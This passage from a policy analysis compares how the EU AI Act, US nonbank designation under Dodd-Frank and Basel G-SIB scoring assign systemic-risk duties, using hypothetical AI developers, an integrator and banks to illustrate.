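A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model takes on fairly few duties. It must document its modification, apply a copyright policy to the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The original provider keeps its own duties, so Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* warns that both firms may have to comply.

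Summaries differ on whether a modifier's systemic-risk duties are also limited to the modification. Orrick reports that all of a modifier's obligations are limited in this way and mentions no exception. The European Commission states the limit when it discusses documentation, copyright and training data, but does not repeat it when it requires the modifier of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission and comply with the further obligations. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, concludes that the modifier must fulfil all the systemic-risk duties.

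The website's reading makes more practical sense because nobody can test a modification separately from the model it changed. If B's fine-tuning makes M better at finding weaknesses in banking software, B can discover this only by testing the whole modified model. Under this reading, B would owe the same four extra duties as A, even for systemic risks unrelated to banking. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of its $400 million revenue, or $12 million.

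B could argue in its notification that training M for banking had made it less capable in general. But the guidelines presume the opposite, so B would have to rebut that presumption. This would be a considerable burden for a firm that might owe none of these duties if A had disclosed one number.

### Integrating a model without modifying it

If B only integrates M into its agent, without modifying it, and A sells M to B in the EU and B sells the agent there, A is responsible for M and B for the agent. If A builds M into its own agent, A has the duties for the model even if it never offers M separately.

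If A sells M to B outside the EU, the European Commission still considers M to be on the EU market once B sells the agent there. A is then M's provider, although it may never have dealt with a European customer. The Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A can avoid this by stating "in a clear and unequivocal way" that M may not be distributed or used in the EU, including by being integrated into systems intended for the EU. If B sells its agent there anyway, the Commission regards B as the provider of M.

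B can therefore become the provider of a model it has never trained. The limit for modifiers wouldn't help, since B hasn't modified anything. B would have to document training it didn't carry out and secure parameters that may be on A's servers, and it probably couldn't do either without A's cooperation. The rule ensures that somebody is responsible for every general-purpose model in use in the EU, and it gives B a strong reason to respect A's exclusion. But if B ignores the exclusion, the duties fall on B, which is less able than A to carry them out.

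When A is the provider, it has to prepare documentation for firms that intend to integrate M and keep that documentation up to date. The Commission's reason is that integrators need to understand a model's capabilities to build products with it and to meet their own obligations. B can submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office if it thinks A has broken the rules for model providers.

The guidelines don't mention a matching duty for B to tell A how its agent behaves. A still has to assess systemic risks from M's use and report serious incidents, and much of the evidence may be in B's logs. A can ask for access in its contract, but B might refuse because those logs contain the banks' confidential data or because A is a competitor.

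### What the high-risk rules will require of B and C

The Act's most detailed rules for AI systems apply to those classed as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under EU product-safety law. Others are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not making payments. B's payment agent is therefore probably not high-risk, in which case the Act does not require B to run a risk-management system to address the risk that the agent misdirects payments at 300 banks. Separate financial regulation may impose duties on B or the banks.

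Suppose B also sells a version of the agent for deciding who gets a loan. B would have to manage the agent's risks, keep technical documentation, ensure that the agent is accurate and secure, and carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. After the sale, B would have to monitor the agent and report serious incidents. Bank C, as the deployer, would have to follow B's instructions, assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights, and assign competent people to oversee it.

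B would need help from its suppliers. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires B and anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that B needs to comply. This would bind D even if its small model does only one job and so falls outside the model rules. D would be exempt if it made that model available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A could not use this exemption, because M is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25 punishable by fines.

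Now suppose B sells only the payment agent, but C starts using it to decide on loans. This change of purpose makes C the provider of a high-risk system, and B is no longer the provider of that system. B must still cooperate by giving C enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining the agent's known limitations and failure modes, and giving C access for testing.

B owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. C would then have a provider's duties without this right to B's help. The rule seems fair to B, which can't prepare for every use a bank might invent. But it also gives every seller a reason to put the same exclusion in its standard terms, and a bank can't assess how an agent fails without examining it.

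None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Suppliers' duties under Article 25 belong to the same part of the Act and start on the same dates.

Products already on the market get more time. If B lawfully sells one unit of its lending agent before December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Developers update agents constantly, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Replacing M with its successor should probably count, even if B leaves its own software untouched, because it would alter much of the agent's behaviour.

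### Who supervises the agent

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most AI systems. The *EU AI Act* originally gave the AI Office powers over a system only when the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Council of the European Union (2026) listed how to redraw this boundary as one of five political issues for its late-April negotiations with the Parliament.

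Under the resulting compromise, the AI Office is exclusively responsible when the model and the system come from the same provider or corporate group. It is also exclusively responsible for systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one firm developed both the model and the system. These include AI in products covered by EU product legislation, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by the police, border authorities or financial institutions.

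A and B are unrelated companies, so the AI Office supervises A's compliance for M, while a national authority supervises B's agent. If A sold an identical agent, the AI Office would supervise that agent too. In both cases, national authorities would supervise the 300 banks, because the Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

If A bought B, supervision of the agent would move from national authorities to the AI Office, even if its software and customers stayed the same. B's fine-tuning could have the same effect. If A chooses not to share its compute figure and B cannot find it out or estimate it, B becomes the provider of the modified M. B has then arguably developed both the model and the system, so the AI Office would supervise the agent.

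The European Parliament and Council justified the division as necessary for coherence with the Commission's powers over models. Officials who have already studied M are well placed to judge an agent built on it, whether A or B builds it, but a national authority judging B's agent may start with much less knowledge of the model. The Omnibus also gave the Office substantial powers over the systems it supervises, including inspecting business premises and imposing daily penalties on firms that don't comply. If a national authority suspects a breach in one of those systems, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must respond within four months.

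A fault that arises from the interaction between the model and the product would be hard to handle under this division. Suppose M sometimes invents an account number, but only when B's payment tool returns an ambiguous reply. The AI Office could test M without the tool and find nothing. B's national authority could find the fault in the agent but has no power to make A change M. Until somebody changes M or the tool, all 300 banks are exposed to the same mistake.

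## United States nonbank designation: designating a financial firm

The AI Act's strictest duties follow from what a developer has trained. The Dodd-Frank Act, a United States law of 2010, instead lets regulators designate a whole company, if it is a financial firm other than a bank. Congress passed it after a crisis in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the insurer AIG nearly did, both outside the supervision that applied to large banks. Section 113 allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mainly of the heads of federal financial regulators, to place such a company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Council has designated four companies, none of which is still under the regime.

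### Which companies, and on what grounds

Only a company that is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities is eligible for designation. Those activities must account for at least 85 per cent of the revenue or assets of the company and its subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve had to define financial activities, and it adopted its rule in April 2013. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that three firms were already close to designation by then, and that business groups had warned of lawsuits if the Council went ahead without the rule.

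A company that doesn't meet the test can still own a subsidiary that does. General Electric made jet engines and turbines, but its lending arm, GE Capital, was plainly a financial company, and the Council designated only GE Capital. If a company organises itself to evade the law, the Council can bring just its financial activities under supervision. The Federal Reserve may then require the company to move those activities into a separate holding company, according to the U.S. Code.

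The Council can designate an eligible company on either of two grounds, restated in its latest proposal, in the Federal Register (2026). The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability. The activities ground can apply to a financially healthy company, such as one whose ordinary trading makes markets fragile. The Council relied on distress in all four of its designations, so nobody knows how the activities ground would work in practice. This matters for AI because most of the feared harms come from products that are working and selling well.

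At least two thirds of the Council's voting members then serving must agree to designate a company, including the chairperson, the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. When all ten voting seats are filled, that means seven votes. The company can ask for a hearing and afterwards challenge the decision in federal court. The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* requires the Council to re-evaluate each designation every year and requires another two-thirds vote to rescind one.

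### What a designated company owes

A designated company has 180 days to register with the Federal Reserve, which then sets stricter standards for it. The U.S. Code lists what the Council may recommend: more capital, limits on borrowing and on short-term debt, enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a run, a plan for winding up the company, caps on exposure to any one counterparty, and requirements for overall risk management. Most of these standards apply to the company's finances as a whole, not to a particular product.

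The Federal Reserve can also demand reports under oath from the company and any subsidiary, and can use much the same enforcement powers as it has over a company that owns a bank. Under the U.S. Code's *Affiliations* section, if supervision would otherwise extend to a company's commercial business, the Federal Reserve must require the company to set up an intermediate holding company for the financial part.

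When the Council recommends standards, it must try to ensure that a small change in a company's size or risk doesn't cause a sharp jump in its duties. Under the AI Act, by contrast, all four extra duties normally begin together at 10²⁵ FLOP. The American approach is fairer to companies near the threshold but takes much longer to put into effect, because a regulator has to write the graduated standards. The Federal Reserve set tailored standards for GE Capital in 2015, two years after its designation. It proposed some for the designated insurers in 2016 but never finished them. AIG and Prudential had to accept examiners and write plans for their own failure, but they left the regime before their capital rules were in place.

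### The numerical screen of 2012

Congress gave the Council a list of considerations and no thresholds. In April 2012 the Council published guidance with a screen for choosing which companies to look at. A company passed into review if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met any one of five further tests:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) written on the company's own debt;
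- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities;
- $20 billion in total debt;
- assets worth at least 15 times its equity;
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 per cent of its assets.

Suppose a lender has $60 billion in assets, $4 billion in equity and $12 billion in debt, all of it long-term. Its other liabilities don't count toward the debt tests. The lender falls below both debt thresholds but exactly meets the leverage threshold of 15 to 1. The Council would then study it using public and regulatory information and, if still concerned, ask the company for more. The Council considered a company's size, its links to other firms, how easily competitors could replace it, its borrowing, the mismatch between its short-term debts and long-term assets, and how closely other authorities already supervised it.

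The screen therefore had much less legal effect than the AI Act's compute threshold. A company caught by the screen took on no new duties, and the Council could still review a company that was not. Under the AI Act, a provider must show that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, whereas section 113 required the Council to justify designating a company, which proved difficult in court.

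### Four designations and how they ended

| Company | Main business | Designated | End of designation | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after the company had shrunk |
| GE Capital | Lending and leasing | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company had sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, mostly on a new analysis |
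| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the clearest case of a company that changed enough to be released from designation. Before the 2008 crisis it relied heavily on short-term borrowing to make longer loans, and when the short-term lending market froze it needed government guarantees for its debt. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time of its release, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term borrowing and reduced its ties to large financial institutions. It no longer owned a US bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses.

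General Electric made the sales partly because of designation and partly because it wanted to concentrate on industry. Most of the borrowers still owed the same money, but to new lenders. Wells Fargo bought much of the commercial lending and Goldman Sachs took over online deposits, so part of the business moved to groups that the Federal Reserve already supervised. This was a decent result for financial stability, because one lightly supervised company no longer combined short-term borrowing with long-term lending, which is a risky mix.

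AIG had also sold businesses and run down the derivatives that nearly destroyed it. Its assets in 2017 were about half what they had been before the crisis. Prudential's release is harder to explain this way because its assets had grown since 2013. The Council released it after reconsidering how quickly policyholders could withdraw their money and how much selling that would force, and after state regulators had gained more authority over the group. The earlier analysis may have been too pessimistic. Roy Woodall, the Council's insurance expert, thought so at the time and voted against designating both Prudential and MetLife. But the Council's membership had changed as well as the evidence, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

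### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife sued in January 2015. The Council had reasoned that if MetLife were in distress, firms that had lent to it or dealt with it would suffer losses, and that policyholders might cash in their policies and force it to sell assets so fast that market prices fell. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the designation. She accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation but objected to how the Council had reached its decision.

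The 2012 guidance had described three of the Council's factors, including borrowing and existing supervision, as ways to judge how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed distress and asked what would follow. Collyer held that the Council had changed its method without admitting or explaining the change, which US administrative law forbids.

She also found that the Council hadn't estimated the damage properly. It had added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife couldn't pay, but hadn't projected their actual losses after collateral and other protections, or shown that losses on that scale would destabilise them. Its own guidance required harm severe enough to damage the wider economy.

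The last objection was that the Council had refused to consider the cost of supervision, which MetLife had argued could itself weaken the company. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous year, and held that a reasonable regulator has to weigh a decision's disadvantages along with its benefits.

The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration, so no higher court has ruled on these questions. The requirement that the council show failure is fairly likely deserves some scepticism. Regulators failed to predict in 2008 that a large insurer would get into trouble, and AIG still had high credit ratings days before its rescue. A council held to this requirement will tend to act late, and publicly finding that a firm is fairly likely to fail could start the run the council fears. Collyer's demand for an estimate of losses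 is easier to defend, because without one almost any very large company could qualify for designation.

A regulator that designates AI developers one at a time would have to show how a particular firm's failure or misconduct would spread, and defend that finding against well-funded legal challenges. The AI Act's compute presumption means the Commission does not have to make that case.

### Could a model do what GE Capital did?

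The Council judged GE Capital by figures that can fall, such as assets, debts and short-term borrowing, but a model's training compute can't fall. Firm A used 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train M, and training M further to remove its ability to attack bank networks would increase that total.

Retiring M is the closest equivalent to selling assets. If A shuts M down and deletes every copy, M can no longer do harm, and little remains for A's duties to cover. This doesn't work if A has already published M's parameters or someone has stolen them. Selling M to another developer wouldn't help much, because M is just as capable whoever owns it. GE Capital's loans, by contrast, became safer, or at least better supervised, after a large bank bought them.

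Annex XIII of the AI Act is closer to a balance-sheet test because its criteria include the number of users. A provider whose model the Commission had designated for its reach could cut its business customers to below 10,000 and ask for a reassessment. M is in the class because of its compute, so A has no clear way out even if it loses customers or M becomes less capable.

A trigger based on the firm would again let a developer leave the class by shrinking, and could make leaving too easy. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending, A could cut its budget to $900 million and leave the class while still selling M to everyone who wants it. GE Capital had got rid of the loans by the time it was released, but A would still have the model that its earlier spending produced. A sensible release rule for developers would have to depend on the models a firm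 still runs and any copies held by others, as well as on this year's budget.

The rule also affects incentives. A financial company can avoid or end supervision by becoming safer at any time. This may partly explain some of GE Capital's sales and MetLife's decision in January 2016 to separate a large part of its US life insurance business. A developer facing a compute threshold has that choice mainly before training. Once M exists, A can reduce the danger and avoid fines by complying, but complying doesn't end its duties. An annual review like the Council's could change this by reassessing whether M still adds anything to the risk.

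### Firms or activities

The dispute over MetLife was also about whether the Council should designate companies at all. Successive administrations have disagreed on this, and the Council's guidance has changed with them.

| Guidance | Where the Council starts | Likelihood of distress | Costs and benefits | Harm that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Companies that pass the screen | Factors for vulnerability, though the Council assumed distress at MetLife | No required test | "Significant damage" to the wider economy |
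| 2019 | Activities | Assessed | Benefits must justify costs | "Severe damage" to the wider economy |
| 2023 | Whichever tool suits the risk | Not assessed | No required test | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Activities | Assessed | Benefits must justify costs | "Severe damage" to the wider economy |

The Council adopted the 2019 version unanimously, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). That version also dropped the numerical screen. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell links the tests of cost and likely distress to Collyer's ruling.

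Supporters of activity-based regulation point to risks that no single company creates. Suppose 200 funds each hold $2 billion of the same hard-to-sell bonds and promise investors their money back within a day. None is near $50 billion, but a run on a few of them can force sales that hurt all 200. Designating the largest would leave the other 199 unchanged, and investors could move their money to those. The Council adds in the Federal Register that singling out one company distorts competition, since its rivals can sell the same product without the same costs, and that the agencies which already regulate a market usually know more about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Council in March 2026, in remarks quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2026), that it should look first at practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms".

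Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks and who worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer, raised a different doubt at the same meeting. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that he questioned whether bank-like regulation would reduce the danger that a nonbank poses. The question was fair for insurers, because they don't fund themselves as banks do and the Federal Reserve spent years trying to decide what capital rules would suit them.

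The case for supervising whole firms rests on the risks that arise when activities are combined, as Borio and colleagues argued for banks. At AIG, one part of the group sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, while its life insurers lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgages. When house prices fell, both parts needed cash at the same time. State insurance officials supervised the insurers, and a federal agency was nominally in charge of the group. A rule for each activity might have helped, but someone also had to notice that the two activities would fail together, and only a supervisor who could see the whole group's balance sheet was well placed to do so.

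A more practical weakness of putting activities first is that the Council generally can't write activity rules itself. Under section 120 of the Act, it can publicly recommend stricter standards to the agency in charge, but the agency can decline. In 2012 the Council proposed recommendations for money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The recommendations probably helped bring about the reforms that the securities regulator adopted in 2014, but those reforms weren't enough to prevent investors from running from some of these funds again in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to step in.

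Both sides claim their approach is faster. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who wants the Council to work with a company and its regulator before designating it, calls designation lengthy and resource-intensive in *Rep. Foster’s Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (2026). MetLife's case supports his view, since about 17 months passed between the last stage of its review and the final vote. But the Council says the main drawback of its own proposal is delay in cases where designation would have dealt with a threat more effectively. It also acknowledges that coordinating several agencies may be less targeted than acting on one company.

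This evidence suggests that activity rules should come first where a regulator with enough power already covers the activity, but that they are a poor substitute for designation where none does. The Council partly conceded this in its 2019 guidance. It expected to consider designation only rarely, and gave the example of a company whose risky activities fall outside any financial regulator's authority.

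### Where the guidance stands in late 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reported. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) described the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation. Besides the changes in the table, the Council would add an "off-ramp". After a preliminary review, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and it would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. GE Capital had to work out its own exit after it was designated, whereas the proposal would let a company avoid designation by dealing with the risks first.

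Six months is a long time in a financial panic, but the Council would keep its emergency power under section 113(f). It could also write to a regulator about a risk and request a written plan by a deadline, which is somewhat stronger than a recommendation but not an order.

Comments closed on 14 May. After the Council discussed them on 15 July, the U.S. Treasury (2026) said that it would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". The official account of the Council's 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and earlier minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore still appears to be in force in late 2026, so the Council is formally free to start with a company. It is unlikely to do so, however, because it has voted unanimously for the opposite approach.

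Congress may make the change harder to reverse. Foster's bill would require by statute that the Council consider alternatives before designating a US company, so a later Council couldn't drop that step by issuing new guidance. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 9 February, and the Senate received it two days later and sent it to its banking committee (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 3682*, 2026).

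### Firms A, B and C under section 113

Suppose that A, integrator B and the 300 banks are all American. A earns $2 billion a year by selling access to models. To be eligible for designation, it would have to make $1.7 billion of that from financial activities or hold 85 per cent of its assets in them. It does neither, so the Council couldn't designate A even if every large bank in the country depended on M. The rule against evasion doesn't change this, because A has no financial business to hide. If A set up a large lending subsidiary, the Council could designate the subsidiary, but the Federal Reserve would then supervise the loans and not M.

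B's case is less clear. Federal Reserve rules treat some processing of financial data for others as a financial activity, so B's income from a payment agent might count. To pass the revenue test, B would need $340 million of its $400 million revenue to come from such work. If its consumer version brings in more than $60 million and isn't itself financial, B fails the test and could qualify only through its assets. It is odd for the outcome to depend on B's mix of revenue, since the danger to the banks is the same either way.

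Even if B were eligible, it would fall far below the old $50 billion screen. Its bankruptcy might inconvenience 300 banks without causing them large losses, so distress is a weak ground for designation. The Council would do better to rely on B's interconnectedness, the ground it has never used. Most of the standards that follow designation would not address the problem. Extra capital helps B survive a bad year but doesn't stop its agent from misreading payment instructions. General risk-management requirements might cover the agent, and the Federal Reserve could examine how B tests it. But section 113 would give the Federal Reserve no authority to make A change M or D change its small model.

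C is a bank, so the nonbank regime does not cover it and it already has a supervisor. If its parent company has at least $250 billion in assets, stricter federal standards apply without a Council vote. The largest banking groups also face a surcharge based on a score.

An activity-based approach applies to the payments more directly. The Council could recommend that bank regulators set standards for any bank that lets an AI agent move money, whether the agent came from B or a competitor. It can also, under a separate power, designate payment, clearing and settlement activities for additional regulation. The Council has at least begun to study the subject, as U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting mentions a presentation on the work of its AI working group. Such standards could require C and the other 299 banks alike to cap the size of an automated payment or keep staff who can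 take over by hand. They could limit the damage from a flaw in M, but the banks would still have to persuade A to repair it, unless regulators used another law that covers a bank's technology suppliers.

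## Global systemically important banks: scoring a corporate group

The surcharge on the largest banking groups depends on a score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on common standards, designed the scoring method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, applies it every year and publishes a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 names, the same number as the year before (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The Committee's decisions have no legal force (BIS, 2026, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*), so national authorities have to put them into effect. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks.

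The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* scores banks on how much damage their failure would do, and leaves out how likely they are to fail. A prudent bank therefore scores the same as a reckless one that does the same business, and a bank can lower its score only by doing less business relative to its competitors. The Committee is open about leaving out likelihood, which the US Council was not in the MetLife case.

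### From balance sheet to score

The Committee collects thirteen indicators from a sample made up of the 75 largest banks in the world, the banks on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. The score for each indicator is the bank's share of the sample total, in hundredths of a percentage point:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

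The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the final score. Suppose Bank G, one of integrator B's 300 customers, is a large international group with total exposures (roughly its loans, investments and commitments to lend) of €1,684 billion. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the sample total for the end of 2024 was €112,282 billion. G's share is therefore 1.5 per cent, which gives it a size score of 150. The table gives invented shares for the rest.

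| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the final score | G's shares, in the same order | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 1.5% | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad (10%), liabilities abroad (10%) | 2.5%, 1.5% | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms, debts to financial firms, securities issued (6.67% each) | 2%, 1.5%, 1% | 150 |
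| Substitutability | Assets held for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | 8%, 10%, 1%, 1% | 633, cut to 500 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 2.8%, 1%, 1% | 160 |

G's five category scores average 232. The Committee caps the substitutability score, which measures how hard a bank's services are to replace, at 500 points. Without that cap, G would score 259.

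A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its score determines its "bucket". Banks in each bucket must hold extra shareholders' capital, set as a percentage of their assets weighted by risk. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists the banks in each bucket.

| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
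| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

G belongs in the second bucket. If its risk-weighted assets are €600 billion, it needs €9 billion of extra capital. Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty so that its high surcharge deters the biggest banks from growing further.

A listed bank must also hold debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares if it fails, help regulators plan how to wind up the whole group, and meet higher expectations for its risk management, data and internal controls, as Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025) describes. These duties apply whichever bucket the bank is in. Supervisors can override the score, for instance by adding a bank that scores below 130 to the list, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their reasons.

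### What shares and averages hide

A bank's score is based on its shares of the sample's totals, so it rises only if the bank grows faster than the others. The sample's total exposures rose by 69 per cent between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, partly because the Committee began to count insurance subsidiaries, while the cutoff stayed at 130. A bank that held a steady 1.5 per cent of total exposures moved no closer to a higher bucket, though its failure would presumably do more damage than before.

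Averaging and the cap together can keep a firm off the list even when the whole system relies on it. A firm that handled every payment made by every bank in the sample, and did nothing else, would score 10,000 for payments. That would give it 3,333 for substitutability, which the cap would reduce to 500. Averaged with zeros in the other four categories, its final score would be 100, too low for the list unless supervisors stepped in. The Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that the substitutability category was affecting banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting more than it had intended. It later said it wanted to find an alternative so that it could remove the cap, but the cap still applied to the scores behind the 2025 list.

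That rule might be tolerable for banks, since a bank that processes a tenth of the world's payments usually does plenty of other business. It would be a poor rule for technology suppliers, which can be small by every other measure and still be very hard to replace.

### Why the Committee scores the whole group

A large bank is usually a parent company with hundreds of subsidiaries, and the Committee scores them together as one consolidated group. The extra capital requirement applies to the group, although a country that hosts a subsidiary may also impose it on that subsidiary. The Committee says it takes this approach because it wants to know what a failure would do to the world economy, and trouble in one part of a group can spread across borders to the rest.

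Scoring the group also stops a bank from lowering its score by splitting itself up on paper. Suppose G moved half of every business into a sister company with the same owner, and the two had no dealings with each other. If they were scored separately, each would have half the shares in the table. Each would score 317 for substitutability, too low for the cap to matter, and 129 overall, one point too low to be listed. G's owner would escape the whole surcharge without giving up any business. With consolidation, the two halves still score 232 together.

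A group's boundary depends partly on accounting. Some countries include a bank's insurance subsidiaries when they supervise the group and others don't, so identical groups based in different countries could have received different scores. The Committee therefore required every bank to include insurance in six of the indicators.

Consolidation doesn't address a risk that many unrelated firms share, as the 200 bond funds did. If 500 small lenders each held €5 billion of loans on office buildings, none would be in the sample, although together their loans would be about one and a half times G's total exposures. Supervisors may also soon have somewhat less information about mid-sized banks. Banks with exposures above €200 billion currently have to disclose the indicators even if the Committee doesn't score them. Raising that threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks and shrink the additional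 reporting pool by 60 per cent, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

The payment agent that B sells to 300 banks is a shared exposure of the same kind. G's payments score reflects what would happen if G alone stopped paying. None of the thirteen indicators measures a bank's dependence on a supplier, so G's score would be 232 whether it used B's agent or its own staff. Members of the Basel Committee (2026) noted at their May meeting that malicious use of the most advanced AI models could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents at banks. That is a concern for supervision generally, and the score doesn't take it into account.

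### Trimming in December

Banks have reported most of the indicators as of the last day of the financial year, which gives a bank near a threshold a reason to shrink for a few days around that date. If G let a fifth of its derivatives lapse in late December and replaced them in January, its derivatives score would fall from 280 to about 225 and its final score from 232 to 228. It would drop into the lowest bucket and need €3 billion less capital, though it would be just as important as before for the rest of the year.

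The Committee has found evidence that banks do this, and calls it window dressing. It attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs, with especially sizeable adjustments in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The practice makes scores inaccurate, and other firms may also find it harder to trade when several of the largest banks withdraw at once. The Committee warned that it "risks disrupting the operations of financial markets", as quoted in The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

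The Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead, and leaned towards daily averages. Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. They represent firms that would bear the cost, but the estimate does leave half of the contraction to other causes. IIF (2024) recommended quarter-end figures, which banks can already produce.

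If the score used four quarter-end figures, trimming only in December would lower Bank G's score by one point, to 231, and leave it in the second bucket. Trimming at the end of every quarter would bring it back to 228. Daily averages cost more to collect but are much harder to game, because ten days of trimming would change the score by only about a tenth of a point. The bank would have to stay smaller for much of the year, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

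The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments to curb window dressing on 16 October and on the same day opened a consultation on its review of the scoring method. The governors who oversee the Committee had endorsed a review of the method's governance and transparency in March.

Training compute can't fall, so a developer couldn't trim it in this way. It might be able to reduce a count of users or customers, especially if it knew the count date and could delay a launch or let some free accounts expire.

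### What a score for AI developers would need

Annex XIII of the AI Act already includes some of the inputs for a score, such as counts of business and end users, but it doesn't weight those counts or combine them across a firm's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger applies to the whole firm but wouldn't show who relies on the firm.

An analogous score for developers would need at least three shares. The table illustrates such a score, using equal weights and invented figures for firm A.

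| Component | What each developer would have to report | A's share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Work its models do for people and firms outside the company | 8% | 800 |
| Dependent firms | Firms that rely on its models, directly or through an integrator | 15% | 1,500 |
| Hard-to-replace services | Services that customers couldn't move to another developer's model within a month | 25% | 2,500 |

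A's average is 1,600, which would be an enormous score for a bank. The Basel cutoff can't be carried over to AI developers, because scores depend on the number of firms in the sample. In a sample of 75 equal banks, each would score 133, just enough to be listed, while ten equal developers would each score 1,000. A regulator would have to choose and justify a new cutoff. It should probably also leave out the Basel cap, which would cut A's third component to 500 and hide the dependence the score is meant to measure.

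Developers sometimes announce usage totals, but each chooses its own date and unit, such as weekly users or the amount of text processed, so nobody can simply add the totals up to get a denominator. If A let customers download M and run it on their own computers, even A might not know how much they used it.

The number of dependent firms is harder to establish from public information. A developer may announce how many business customers it has, but A's records may not include the 300 banks that rely on B. A regulator would have to collect that information from B or the banks, as EU financial authorities do to identify critical technology suppliers.

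The third figure probably doesn't exist in a usable form, even privately. A bank may believe it could replace M in a week, then find that it takes longer because its staff have adapted their instructions and checks to the way M behaves. Measuring this would require trial switches and agreement on what counts as success. The Basel Committee gets comparable figures by making every bank in the sample fill in the same template, and its instructions for the end of 2025 run to 59 pages. It also publishes the sample totals, so a bank can work out its own score.

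Scoring A as a group would close one gap in the AI Act. If A had five separately trained models, each with 9,000 business users in the EU, none would reach the 10,000-user threshold in Annex XIII. A group score would count all 45,000, less any overlap. It would not include B, which is a separate company, so a regulator would also have to score B to find out how much the banks rely on B's agent.

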